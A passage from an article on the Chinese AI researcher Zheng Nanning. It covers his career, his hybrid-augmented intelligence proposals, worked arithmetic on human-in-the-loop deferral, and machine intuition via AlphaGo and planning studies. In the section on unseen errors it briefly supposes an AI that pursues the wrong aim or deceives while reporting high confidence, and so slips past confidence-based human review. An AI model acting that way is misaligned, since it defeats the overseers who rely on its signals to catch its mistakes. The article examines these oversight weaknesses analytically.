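# Zheng Nanning: hybrid-augmented intelligence and his outlook on general AI

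## Who Zheng Nanning is and how his views can be known

Zheng Nanning (郑南宁, born 1952; Zheng is the family name) is a Chinese engineer who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) that extracts information from images. He is a professor and former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University in north-western China. He argues for what he calls hybrid-augmented intelligence, which is AI that includes either a human participant or a model of how humans think. On 25 April 2025 he lectured on AI to the Politburo, the top leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

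Three questions about Zheng's outlook matter to people who follow Chinese AI policy: whether he thinks machines can reach the full range of human abilities, how much he thinks they should decide for themselves, and what he thinks should stay in human hands. He has touched on all three in public for about a decade, but often in joint papers or before officials, so it takes some care to work out what he believes.

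### Career

Zheng is a senior editor of the transport journal of IEEE ITSS, an international engineering society. The society's editors' page, *T-ITS Editorial Board Members*, gives the clearest set of dates for his education. He graduated in electrical engineering from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1975, took a master's degree there in information and control engineering in 1981, and received his doctorate from Keio University in Japan in 1985. His Xi'an Jiaotong University staff page, *郑南宁*, gives the same year for his doctorate and lists his employment there as starting in October 1975, so he has apparently worked for the university his whole career.

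In an interview with Lu and Ma for the state newspaper China Daily (*AI tech learning to learn in Xi'an*, 2016), Zheng recalled arriving in Japan in 1981 during an upsurge of AI research. After he returned home in 1985, the Chinese government decided to prioritize AI in its five-year plan for 1986–90. In 1986 he and Xuan Guorong founded Xi'an Jiaotong University's Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, with Xuan as its first director. Later tributes simplify this history a little. According to the university's *CAE member Zheng Nanning wins 2020 Outstanding Teaching Award* (2020), the committee behind a national teaching prize credited Zheng with establishing China's earliest AI research institution, without mentioning Xuan.

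His research fields are computer vision, pattern recognition (getting machines to sort data such as images into categories), the design of computing hardware for AI, and cognitive computing, by which he means software or hardware that imitates how the brain perceives, reasons and decides. The Chinese Academy of Engineering elected him in 1999, and the IEEE, the international body for electrical engineers, made him a fellow in 2005. He was also vice-president of the university from 1999 to 2003, according to China Vitae, an online directory of Chinese careers, and its president from 2003 to 2014, according to IEEE ITSS. He became president of the Chinese Association of Automation, the national society for control engineering, in 2013.

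Much of the rest of his record is advisory work for the state. According to the World Robot Conference's *ZHENG Nanning*, he sat on the first expert advisory committee on "informatization", the government's word for bringing computing into the economy and administration, and on the State Council's committee on academic degrees. IEEE ITSS adds that he led the expert group steering a major research plan of the National Natural Science Foundation and, from 2011, directed the expert advisory committee of a national science and technology project.

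Zheng may also have been chief scientist for information science in the 863 Program, a state scheme for high technology. In the early 2000s the programme's aims included key technologies for China's information infrastructure and patents with industrial potential, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*. An anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, profiling Zheng after the Politburo lecture, says he held this post but gives no dates. IEEE ITSS list several posts of similar weight but not this one, so it is plausible but less certain than the others.

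He also helped to create one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI, so his ideas about what AI is reach students as well as officials. Zou (2019), in *AI major now available at universities*, quotes him as saying that the university began considering such a degree in 2016 and opened an experimental class of 55 students in 2018. In 2019 the education ministry approved AI-related majors at 35 universities, including Xi'an Jiaotong. Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU attends WAIC in Shanghai* (2025) presents the university as the pioneer of the country's first such programme. That may be fair to the 2018 class, but the ministry's 2019 list included 34 other universities. Zheng was chief editor of a book setting out what an AI undergraduate should learn, and he leads the AI part of a ministry curriculum project, the "101 Plan". Xi'an Jiaotong University's *Ministry of Education's 101 Plan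 accomplishments in industrial intelligence released at XJTU* (2025) describes the project's results.

### What an academician is

In China, "academician" is a formal title for members of two national academies, one for science and one for engineering. Wang (2025), in *Science, engineering academies add members*, calls it the highest academic title a Chinese researcher can hold. The academies elect new members every two years. In November 2025 they added 144 from China and 51 from abroad, which brought the science academy to 908 Chinese members. Its new members averaged 57 years of age, while Zheng was about 47 when the engineering academy elected him.

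The title is an honour, not a job, though newspapers sometimes miss this. Zou, for example, calls Zheng a researcher "at" the academy. The title also carries a public duty. The Chinese Academy of Engineering describes itself as both an honorary and an advisory institution, and the InterAcademy Partnership's *Chinese Academy of Engineering*, an entry in an international directory of academies, lists strategic studies and advice on national decisions among the academy's missions. This arrangement is convenient for a ministry because existing members have already vetted the adviser by vote, and the adviser usually runs a laboratory and knows what can be built.

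This position also has a drawback, because people in it often recommend spending in fields where their own institutes work. Zheng directs a national key laboratory whose name contains the words "human-machine hybrid augmented intelligence". He may well be correct when he tells the state that this is the right direction for AI, but he certainly has an interest in recommending it.

### The basic terms

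Machine learning is the method behind most current AI. Engineers give a program many examples of a task instead of writing out the rules for it. They measure how far the program's answers are from the right ones and adjust its internal numbers slightly to reduce the error. They repeat this many times.

Zheng gave a lecture at a training academy for officials in Shanghai on 2 July 2026, which 喻 (2026) reported in *郑南宁院士谈具身智能* ("Academician Zheng Nanning on embodied intelligence"). He compared a trained system to a mathematical function that turns an image into a category, or a description of the surroundings into an action. The large language models behind chatbots learn mainly by predicting the next word, or fragment of a word, in a text. Zheng said that a model has to pick up grammar, meaning, knowledge and patterns of reasoning to predict well, and that this simple aim produces complex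 abilities at sufficient scale. He does not accept that the model therefore understands the world as a person does.

Narrow AI handles a particular task or field, while general AI, or AGI, would handle the full range of human cognitive tasks. In the 2026 lecture, Zheng described today's mainstream AI as narrow, saying that it outperforms people in some areas but lacks generality and has great difficulty learning by itself across fields. The boundary is debatable, since a single language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about law. ChinaTalk's contributor considers such models broader than Zheng does, citing how much they can learn from a prompt alone.

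Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a human decision. It is easily confused with generality, but a system can have either one without the other. A lift controller chooses which floor to serve next on its own but can do nothing else. A chatbot may discuss almost any subject while a person decides whether to act on each answer. So someone can doubt that general AI is near and still worry about machines acting alone, or expect general AI soon and want people to approve everything it does.

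In a human-in-the-loop design, a person is a permanent part of the system and can change its outcome. For example, software might read medical scans and pass the doubtful ones to a doctor, who makes the final decision. A supervisor who receives a log of the decisions a week later is not in the loop in this sense.

Human-in-the-loop systems are one of the two forms of hybrid-augmented intelligence. In the other, engineers build a model of human cognition into the software, and such a machine might run with nobody present. The word "hybrid" therefore does not guarantee human control.

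Embodied intelligence is AI that learns and acts through a physical body interacting with its surroundings. Zheng stresses the closed loop in which the system acts, the world responds, and the response improves the system's intelligence and may alter its structure. He is impatient with equating embodied intelligence with humanoid robots. He told his Shanghai audience that a humanoid is one possible carrier, and that the test of any embodied system is whether it solves a real problem outside the demonstration video.

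### How far each source can be trusted

The text of Zheng's Politburo lecture, the obvious source for what he tells people in power, is not public. ChinaTalk's contributor notes that the Politburo shares neither a broadcast nor the slides of these sessions. The public gets only a summary of the closing remarks by Xi Jinping, the party's General Secretary. Even if the script leaked, some of the words might not be Zheng's own, because party functionaries work with the lecturer beforehand to fit the talk to the leader's priorities, according to the same contributor.

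That leaves his papers, his advice, his public talks and the official record. A co-authored survey shows what Zheng was willing to endorse in front of other specialists, but seldom which sentences are his. A policy paper shows what he wants the state to do, argued in terms he expects officials to accept. A speech comes closest to his own voice, but he tailors it to his audience, and most readers get it through a reporter's paraphrase. An official summary of a closed meeting shows what the leadership wanted the public to hear, and is weak evidence of what the invited expert believes.

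Translation is a further problem with newspaper interviews. Lu and Ma quote Zheng in English defining robustness as adaptability to "users' errors, target deviation, error model and even non-modeling objects". An engineer can guess that this describes a system that copes with mistaken users, shifting goals, faults in its own model of the situation, and things its designers never modelled, but that is the reader's interpretation. It would be unwise to rely heavily on the exact English wording of any remark that reached print this way.

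The setting of the July 2026 lecture matters for similar reasons. He was speaking at an academy for party and government officials, where a speaker has good reason to dwell on practical applications and play down fashionable machines. Most of what 喻 published is paraphrase, with only a few sentences in quotation marks. But a statement as plain as his denial that AI understands the world like a person is hard to misreport, and readers can check it against his writing for engineers.

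Comparing his statements in this way is the best method available. If Zheng makes the same claim to fellow researchers, to officials and to a newspaper over several years, it is probably his own view and not a courtesy to one audience. A claim that appears once, in a document with many signatures, deserves less weight. The machines his group has built also help, because an engineer building a working system must commit to where a person can intervene, which a speech doesn't require. Experiments by other researchers can help show whether he is right, but not what he thinks.

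Comparing sources also shows differences between Zheng's statements. In September 2016 he told Lu and Ma that increasingly powerful AI must remain "completely under human control", and that people need AI that helps them "rather than taking their place". Five months later he and his colleagues published the survey that sets out his programme, *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* (2017), in which they claimed that however intelligent machines become, they cannot completely replace humans. The interview is about what machines should be allowed to do, while the survey is about what they will ever be able to do. If the survey is right, people will keep a place in the system because the work cannot go on without them. If machines turn out to be able to manage alone, the wish Zheng expressed in the interview would still apply, but somebody would have to enforce it.

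## The design that keeps a person in the loop

The survey *Hybrid-augmented intelligence* is Zheng's fullest account of how engineers could keep people inside an AI system. It runs to 27 pages in the February 2017 issue of *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, and Xi'an Jiaotong University's records list 373 later works that cite it. Zheng is the first and corresponding author. Seven of his eight co-authors came from his own institute, and the eighth, Wang Feiyue, came from a state laboratory for the control of complex systems. Zheng therefore very probably held the survey's central proposals himself.

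The English abstract proposes bringing "human cognitive capabilities" into AI systems, where the Chinese abstract has 人的作用, "the role people play". This may be only a translator's choice, but the difference matters a little for control, because a role needs somebody to fill it, while engineers can try to copy a capability into software.

### The definition and the loop

The survey's Definition 1 describes human-in-the-loop hybrid-augmented intelligence as an intelligent model that requires human interaction. A person is always part of the system, influences its outcome, and gives a further judgement when the computer's result has low confidence. Zheng and his colleagues add that this helps with problems and requirements that machine learning can't easily learn or classify. Definition 2 covers the other form, which is based on cognitive models.

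A diagram in the survey shows the process as a loop. Engineers first train a model on data. The model then predicts something about a new case, such as whether a scan shows a tumour, and the system attaches a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. The prediction stands if the score is high, but a person judges the case if it is low. The person's answer goes into the training data and the knowledge base (the system's store of facts and rules), which should help the model handle similar cases better later.

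This design depends on the confidence score, which can be produced in several ways. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) describe a model built at Google DeepMind that checks whether sentences written by AI are true. They ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and took the most common verdict. The confidence score was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict.

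AIhub's *Rethinking human in the loop for artificial augmented intelligence* (2022) gives results for a system that completed the full loop, including retraining. The model was confident about 72.2% of the new data, and 90.2% of those predictions were right. People had to label only the remaining data. The confidence score also identified unfamiliar material fairly well, with 82.6% of items from categories new to the model receiving low confidence.

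Zheng and his co-authors also want the loop to reduce human participation as far as possible, so that the computer does most of the work, and they say it can avoid the risk of AI getting out of control. These aims conflict because every answer a person gives helps the model to work without that person next time. If the loop works as intended, people see a shrinking share of the cases, though they remain "part of the system" under Definition 1.

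Definition 1 also gives people influence over the outcome, which is weaker than control. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (2021), a paper on designing AI around its users, cites the survey for the idea that a system should hand over to a person when its confidence is low. But it calls for "human-controlled" hybrid intelligence and treats who is in control as a separate question that designers have to settle.

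The word "hybrid" is also open to dispute. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), which classifies the ways people take part in running AI systems, calls human and machine intelligence hybrid only if the person could not have reached the same judgement without the system, and complementary if they could have. By that test, a doctor who receives a doubtful scan and reads it afresh is complementary to the system. That is probably an advantage for oversight, because a person who forms an independent view is better able to notice when the machine is wrong.

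### How much the hand-over saves

Some simple arithmetic shows when the loop reduces errors. Let d be the share of cases that go to people. Let m_high be the machine's error rate on the high-confidence cases it keeps, and h_low the human error rate on the low-confidence cases that people receive. The error rate of the whole system is then

E = (1 − d)·m_high + d·h_low

If the machine worked alone, it would also decide the low-confidence cases, with an error rate of m_low. Its total would be (1 − d)·m_high + d·m_low. Subtracting one total from the other gives the gain from adding people:

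d·(m_low − h_low)

Handing cases to people helps only if they make fewer mistakes than the machine would on those cases, and the size of the benefit depends on how many cases they receive. The machine's performance on the cases it keeps does not affect the gain. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) likewise splits the expected accuracy of a hand-over system into a human part and a machine part.

Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and passes a tenth of them to people. The table compares two machines that would each make 480 errors working alone. They differ in how well their confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

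| | Informative score | Less informative score |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's errors on the 9,000 cases it keeps | 180 (2%) | 405 (4.5%) |
| Machine's errors on the other 1,000, if it decided them | 300 (30%) | 75 (7.5%) |
| People's errors on those 1,000 | 100 (10%) | 50 (5%) |
| Total, machine alone | 480 | 480 |
| Total with the hand-over | 280 | 455 |

People remove 200 errors when they use the informative score. With the less informative one they remove only 25, even though they review the same number of cases and make fewer mistakes of their own. A buyer who knew only that both machines were 95.2% accurate could not tell which would benefit more from a human reviewer.

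The DeepMind results fit the formula closely. The model judged 1,918 sentences and was right about 87.7% of them. Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences with a confidence score of 0.62 or lower. On those, the model was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote of the human raters 71.3%. With d at about 0.146 and a difference in error rates of 10.8 percentage points, the formula gives a gain of about 1.6 points. The combined system's measured accuracy was 89.3%, 1.6 points above the model's alone. Accuracy rose even though the raters did worse than the model over the whole set, where their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time.

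Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used past German mammograms to simulate screening in which the AI decided the cases it was confident about and a radiologist decided the rest. At two test sites, the AI alone found 84.6% of the cancers, compared with 87.2% for a single radiologist, and raised more false alarms. The combination found 2.6 percentage points more cancers than the radiologist alone, with fewer false alarms. Vara, the company that makes the software, funded the work and employed several of the researchers. A simulation on old images also can't show how radiologists would behave when using the system. Still, the result shows that an AI less accurate than a radiologist can improve screening if its confidence score is informative enough.

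Passing a model's uncertain questions to people can also lower accuracy. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with members of the public on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long texts and deception. On a set of questions where the model had low confidence, it was right 37.7% of the time, while unaided people were right 28.4% of the time. Passing all of those questions to people would have added about nine errors per hundred, because most of the questions that were hard for the model were even harder for them.

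When Xu and colleagues chose more carefully which answers to take from people, accuracy over the full test set rose from 68.9% to 69.3%, a difference too small for their study to distinguish from chance. They attribute the small gain partly to the confidence score, which was distributed similarly over right and wrong answers. The exact figures will not carry over to other systems, because specialists might have done better than the volunteers and GPT-5-mini is no longer a leading model. The problem with the score could still occur in other systems, because a more accurate model does not necessarily produce confidence scores that better separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

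Researchers call this kind of hand-over "learning to defer", and they have a more exact rule for it than the survey's. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the system should hand a case to the expert if the machine's expected loss exceeds the expert's by more than the cost of calling the expert. An older version, which the paper traces to work by Chow in 1970, lets a machine decline a case without modelling how well anyone else would handle it. The survey's loop is close to this version, since a low score triggers the hand-over whether or not the person is likely to do better. *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (2025) cites earlier proofs that a simple confidence threshold falls short of the best possible result. The usual remedy is to train a separate model to decide which cases to hand over.

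A system can also ask a person for information instead of a whole decision. *To Ask or Not to Ask* gives an example where the expert knows something about the case that the machine does not. Handing the case over discards what the machine has worked out, so it is more accurate to ask the expert for the missing information and combine the two. For instance, a doctor might report what she felt when examining a lump, and the software would weigh this together with the scan. This could improve accuracy, but the software would still make the final judgement, so it would not suit someone whose main aim is human control.

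Likewise, the exact rule for handing over assigns cases to people because they are good at them, and assigns them fewer as the machine improves. If the machine became better at everything, people would get no cases. So a loop that includes people only for their accuracy doesn't secure the complete human control that Zheng asked for in 2016. A designer who wanted that control would have to require human decisions even where they add errors.

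### The errors nobody sees

In the survey's design, people review only the cases with low confidence scores, so a wrong answer with a high score is not checked. In the worked example, 180 of the 280 remaining errors are of this kind with the informative score, and 405 of 455 with the less informative one. The figures from Jain and colleagues imply something similar for their real system. Of roughly 205 errors left after the hand-over, about 125 were confident mistakes by the model that no human rater would have checked, so better reviewers would not have caught them.

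Retraining doesn't solve this either, because the human answers added to the training data all concern low-confidence cases. The model therefore gets little correction where it was confident but wrong. The system that AIhub describes retrains on the model's own confident answers as well as on human labels. About one in ten of those confident answers was wrong, so the model was partly trained on its own mistakes as if they were correct.

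This weakens the claim that the loop can avoid the risk of AI getting out of control. The loop protects against failures that show up as low confidence, but a system that was pursuing the wrong aim, or that misread a situation unlike anything in its training, might well report high confidence. The results from Xu and colleagues on spotting deception are worrying because the confidence score was no better than chance at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones, and deception is among the things an overseer would most want to catch.

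Zheng and his co-authors partly address this problem in their discussion of public security, where the system sends results to experts when its confidence is low or when the result would have a high impact. This is an improvement, because a confident mistake about something important now reaches a person. But they include this rule only for public security, not in the general loop.

There is a good theoretical case for extending this design. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for human review based on the possible loss, the reviewer's own error rate and the cost of the review. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of misreading an invoice, a human checker has a 0.5% chance of getting it wrong, and a check costs $5. Checking a $100 invoice saves 50 cents on average, so it isn't worth doing. Checking a $100,000 invoice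 saves $500 on average. The machine's confidence is the same in both cases, so no single confidence threshold can be right for both.

Under an impact rule, someone must still decide in advance which results count as important. If the software estimates importance, the original problem returns in another form, because no person reviews a serious matter that the software rates as trivial.

A simpler safeguard is to have people check some of the cases the machine is confident about. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme, with software that flags payments likely to be wrong. When the software flagged only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing just the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target. Adding ordinary human review of unflagged cases raised this to 25. When the software flagged every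 error it could detect, the numbers were 21 and 27, so the combined approach depended less on how well the software worked. These results are simulated, but the logic applies to any loop of this kind. Reviewing unflagged cases is also one of the few ways an operator can find out how many of the machine's confident judgements are wrong.

In German breast screening, radiologists read every examination even when they used AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed about 460,000 women at 12 sites. The AI was a later version of the software that Leibig and colleagues had tested. Among the 260,739 women whose radiologists used it, it tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal. Radiologists read these more quickly, taking a median of 16 seconds, compared with 30 for examinations without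 a tag. They found 20 cancers in the tagged examinations, or about one in 7,700. Leaving those examinations to the AI alone would have missed all 20 at that screening.

The software also had a "safety net", which worked in the opposite direction from the survey's loop. The radiologist read the images first, and if she judged them normal but the AI rated them highly suspicious, she got an alert and had to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 such alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is about ten times as many cancers as radiologists found by overriding the AI's "normal" tags. Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some of the authors worked for Vara, so the comparison with ordinary screening is less secure than a randomized trial. The cancer counts don't depend on that comparison, and they suggest that screening is most accurate when the radiologist and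 the AI check each other, which is a richer design than the survey's.

A threshold also has to be kept up to date. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when researchers installed Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, in a test that did not affect care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset the threshold. Until somebody notices such a shift, the system may send people too many cases or, more dangerously, too few.

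### Doctors, security analysts and the people they decide about

In the survey's medical application, the person in the loop is the doctor. Its main example is IBM's Watson, which advises doctors on diagnosis and treatment. Watson turned out to be an unlucky choice. Fortune (2018) reported on internal documents, obtained by the medical news site Stat, that described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" for cancer patients. Watson's trainers had used hypothetical cases instead of real patient data. No patients were harmed, and IBM called the account inaccurate and out of date. The company later agreed to sell its Watson Health assets to an investment firm (ITPro, *IBM to sell off Watson Health assets*).

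The failure of one product doesn't refute the design, and bad advice is a reason to have a doctor there. But the doctor can't rely on the system to flag bad advice, because faulty training can produce it along with a high confidence score. She needs the knowledge and time to disagree with the system, and a loop that aims to minimize human participation is likely to give her less practice at doing so.

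In the public security application, software sifts large amounts of information for signs of danger, and a security analyst judges the doubtful or important results. The field is broad, and the survey cites works on national security, scanning for drugs and explosives, and sentiment analysis, in which software detects opinions and moods in text.

The doctor and the analyst both operate the system. The patient and the person under surveillance are outside the loop, although the decisions are about them. Definition 1 requires only that some human be able to change the outcome. A hospital could meet it even if its doctors made every decision with the software and the patient never learned that a machine had taken part. In the German study, which came fairly close to this in one respect, radiologists decided for each examination whether to use the AI, and the women did not know which group they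 would be in.

The error formula has the same gap, because E is an average over all patients. All 180 confident errors in the worked example could affect one group of patients, perhaps one that was rare in the training data, without changing the total. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists unequal error rates between groups among the risks of hand-over systems. It also lists confusion about who is accountable when a model and a person share a decision. For example, a patient who wants to complain about a confident error may find that no doctor made the decision.

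Patients at least want roughly what their doctors want, and a biopsy can eventually show who was right. Public security often has neither safeguard. The analyst works for the organization doing the watching, and a false alarm that takes up an hour of the analyst's time may lead to an interrogation for the person flagged. If no independent evidence ever shows that the suspicion was mistaken, the analyst's judgement goes back into the training data as the correct answer and the system learns to repeat it. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't protect the person watched. If the software correctly identifies someone who has criticized an official, and an expert confirms it, the loop has worked as designed, with no increase in E.

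## Intuition, causal models and memory: the brain-inspired half of the programme

In the other form of hybrid-augmented intelligence, engineers try to give the machine some of the abilities that a person in the loop would supply, such as quickly sizing up an unfamiliar situation or working out why something happened. The better they succeed, the less reason designers have to involve a person. This half of the programme therefore tends towards machine autonomy, even though Zheng uses one name for both halves.

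### Definition 2 and its six components

Definition 2 in the 2017 survey covers hybrid-augmented intelligence based on cognitive computing, Zheng's term for software or hardware that imitates the brain. Zheng and his co-authors single out causal models, intuitive reasoning models and associative memories as the parts to build. An associative memory finds a stored item from part of its content or from something related to it, much as a few notes can bring back a whole song.

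The framework has six interrelated components: understanding, verifying, planning, evaluating, attention and perception. For example, a driver who sees a ball roll into the street perceives the whole scene and focuses her attention on the ball. She understands that a child may be following it, and verifies this by glancing between the parked cars. She plans to brake, then evaluates whether the car is slowing fast enough. She may return to any of the earlier steps depending on what she sees next.

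This is a reasonable list of what a capable system has to do. But the components are defined only by their functions, and an engineer would still have to decide what information each one passes to the others, in what form, and what happens when their outputs conflict.

Definition 2 is also much looser than Definition 1. Definition 1 has a yes-or-no test, whether a person can change a system's outcome, but almost any neural network imitates the brain in some respect. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) treat an ordinary image-processing network as a simulation of the visual cortex in *Brain Inspired Cognitive Model with Attention for Self-Driving Cars*, a paper with Zheng as corresponding author. By that standard, much of modern AI already meets Definition 2, so calling a system "hybrid" in this sense does little to distinguish it from other AI.

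### Intuition as a place to start searching

The survey breaks intuitive reasoning into selective encoding, selective combination and selective comparison. The psychologists Janet Davidson and Robert Sternberg used the same three terms in the 1980s to explain insight. In the driver's case, encoding means picking out the ball and ignoring the shop signs. Combination means joining the ball, the parked cars and the nearby school into one situation. Comparison means matching that situation with earlier experiences of children running after balls.

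She also needs a cognitive map, an internal model of her surroundings and her place in them. It includes the width of the street, the car behind her and her speed. In Zheng's account, the brain searches a decision space (here, braking, swerving or carrying on) until it finds a choice that matches the map at the least cost.

Edward Tolman coined the term "cognitive map" for a mental layout of physical surroundings, but neuroscientists now apply it more widely. *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of links between neuroscience and AI, reports mounting evidence that the hippocampus and connected regions encode abstract variables and the structure of tasks as well as physical space, placing related experiences near each other. This helps Zheng's case, because such a map could support decisions unrelated to navigation.

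The survey's phrase "matches the map at the least cost" still isn't an algorithm. *Cognitive maps are generative programs* (2025) shows how much more precise the idea has to become before a computer can use it. Its planner works under partial observability, meaning that it cannot see everything relevant. The formal problem specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, a reward for each outcome, a discount on later rewards, an initial belief about the true state, and a rule for updating that belief after each observation. One module builds a map from structure it discovers in the surroundings, and another plans with fragments of that map. The survey's phrase leaves most of these choices open, including what counts as a cost.

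Zheng and his co-authors describe intuition more precisely in computational terms. They treat a decision as a search for the lowest point on a landscape of costs. A search that only moves downhill stops in the first valley it reaches, which may be a local minimum, lower than everything nearby but not the lowest point overall. Intuition supplies a good starting point, so the search is more likely to end in the deepest valley.

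Suppose the cost of choosing x is

f(x) = x⁴ − 4x² + x

Gradient descent, the standard way of moving downhill, repeatedly replaces x with x − η·f′(x), where f′(x) = 4x³ − 8x + 1 is the slope and η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.05, a search from x = 1 moves to 1.15, then 1.26, then 1.31, and settles near 1.35, where the cost is about −2.6. A search that differs only in starting from x = −1 moves to −1.25, then −1.41, then −1.46, and settles near −1.47, the global minimum, where the cost is about −5.4.

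The ridge between the valleys lies at about x = 0.13, so a vague intuition is enough if it puts the search on the correct side. A computer could also solve a problem this small without intuition. A random start between −2 and 2 leads to the better valley about 53% of the time, and five random starts would all fail only about 2% of the time.

Random starts almost never work when there are many variables. If the function being minimized were the sum of f over 20 separate variables, a random start would have to fall on the correct side for all 20 at once, which would happen about three times in a million. A programmer could solve that problem one variable at a time, but real decisions can seldom be divided into independent parts.

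In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested a closely related idea on simulated tasks. Their basic planner uses a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. The planner tries 300 candidate actions, keeps the best 30, generates new candidates around those, and does this for 30 rounds. To find out whether poor predictions caused its failures, they replaced the world model with the simulator, which made the predictions exact. The planner still failed 139 of 600 attempts to push a block to a target. In 127 of those failures, none of the candidates at either of the recorded planning stages would have reached the goal.

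They then kept the learned world model and added what they call an intuition model, trained on recorded demonstrations to recognize promising actions. Before each search, the system finds the situation most like the present one among 3,000 stored demonstrations and starts its search around what the demonstrator did. The intuition model also helps score the candidates.

| Task | World model alone | Exact predictions | World model plus intuition |
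|---|---|---|---|
| Moving through a doorway to a goal | 87.7% | 85.5% | 99.2% |
| Pushing a block to a target | 66.2% | 76.8% | 94.7% |

On these two tasks, knowing where to search helped much more than predicting perfectly. Gao and colleagues also prove that when a search has a limited number of tries, where its proposals fall sets an upper limit on its success, however the predictor was trained. This is good support for Zheng's claim that intuition makes a search succeed, though the failures differ a little from those in the gradient example, where the search settles for something only locally best. Here the planner mostly never tried anything that would work. A planner allowed many more tries might also need intuition less.

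Intuition helped less on other tasks, adding 2.8 percentage points on one that involved lining up a T-shaped block and only 0.7 on one that involved moving a jointed arm. On the arm task, the system mostly planned without intuition. A gate checks whether the retrieved action scores clearly better than random ones, and if it doesn't, the planner uses the world model alone. The survey's account of intuition as a starting point for search needs a check like this, because a confident but wrong intuition would start the search in the wrong place. The gate resembles the confidence threshold in the human-in-the-loop design, but it sends doubtful cases to another program instead of a person.

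### AlphaGo and the "Go sense"

The survey's main example of machine intuition is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Go player Lee Sedol in March 2016. Go is hard to search because a player typically has about 250 legal moves at each turn. AlphaGo used two kinds of neural network to cope with this. A policy network estimated how likely a strong player was to choose each move, and a value network estimated who was winning. Zheng and his co-authors regard what these networks learned from 30 million positions as a "Go sense". They regard the tree search, which explores possible continuations, as explicit reasoning.

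The way AlphaGo joined the two parts is worth following, because it shows the networks narrowing the search. At each step the program explores the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N)

Q is the average result of the continuations the search has explored from that move, P is the probability the policy network gives the move, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose two moves have the same Q, but the network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.05. The search will try the first move nine times before the two scores are equal, since 0.5/(1 + 9) = 0.05. If the first move turns out badly, its Q falls and the search switches to the second sooner. The value network also saves work, because the program can evaluate a position without playing every continuation to the end.

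AlphaGo therefore supports the general claim that learned judgement can shrink a search. It fits less well with the idea that intuition chooses where the search starts, because its networks guide the search at every branch.

The idea that intuition is a kind of recognition predates the survey. According to *Intuitive interaction flow* (2024), the AI pioneer Herbert Simon regarded intuition as efficient information processing and thought that machines could simulate it through basic pattern recognition. The same paper contrasts this with accounts from phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, in which an expert's immediate response comes from a deep grasp of context. AlphaGo can't settle that disagreement, because almost everything relevant to a game of Go is on the board and the program never has to work out the context.

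Zheng and his co-authors complained that people had encoded knowledge into AlphaGo by hand and that it had no associative memory. The first complaint was fair at the time. AlphaGo's first policy network learned from human games, and its designers gave it hand-picked features, such as how close a group of stones was to capture.

In October 2017, eight months after the survey appeared, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero. The program was given the rules and the positions of the stones, but no human games and no features of that kind. It began by playing at random, and after three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. The first complaint therefore applied to one version of the program, not to the method. The designers still supplied the rules, but a later DeepMind program, MuZero, learned its own model of how each game worked and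 used it in its search.

AlphaGo Zero also changed the relationship between intuition and reasoning. Its network produces move probabilities p and a predicted result v. The search then produces improved move probabilities π, and the finished game gives the true result z. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π·log p

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first term makes the predicted result more accurate, and the second moves the network's instincts towards what the search concluded. The next search then starts with better instincts. In the survey, intuition guides explicit reasoning. In AlphaGo Zero the influence also runs the other way, and this feedback is much of the reason the program could learn without a teacher.

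The second complaint also applied to AlphaGo Zero, which had no associative memory either. But it played Go at a superhuman level, so that skill doesn't require associative memory. The complaint makes more sense as a remark about generality. A person can apply an idea from Go to a military or business decision, while AlphaGo Zero could only play Go. Adding a memory would not have changed that, because the program would still have had only Go to store in it.

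### Causes and memories

Causal models are the second item in Definition 2. Zheng and his co-authors discuss causal schemas, which are simple templates for how causes produce effects. A machine needs something like these schemas because two things can occur together without either causing the other.

For example, suppose it rains on 20% of days. Umbrellas fill the street on 90% of rainy days and 5% of dry ones, and the road is wet only when it rains. A program that has learned these patterns from photographs will be about 82% sure that the road is wet when it sees umbrellas, and it will be right to be. But if a shop gives away umbrellas and everybody opens one, the chance of a wet road stays at 20%. In the notation of causal inference,

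P(wet | umbrellas) = 0.82, but P(wet | do(umbrellas)) = 0.20

The first number is enough for a program that only predicts, but a program that acts on the world needs the second, because its actions change things. Photographs alone may not provide the second number, since they would look the same if umbrellas caused rain. To get it, the program has to intervene, learn from records of others' interventions, or start with assumptions about what can cause what. A causal schema is one way to supply those assumptions.

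For memory, the survey turns to memory networks, which keep stored records separate from the network's other numbers. The network compares a question q with the label mᵢ of each record and gives each record a weight

wᵢ = exp(q·mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·mⱼ)

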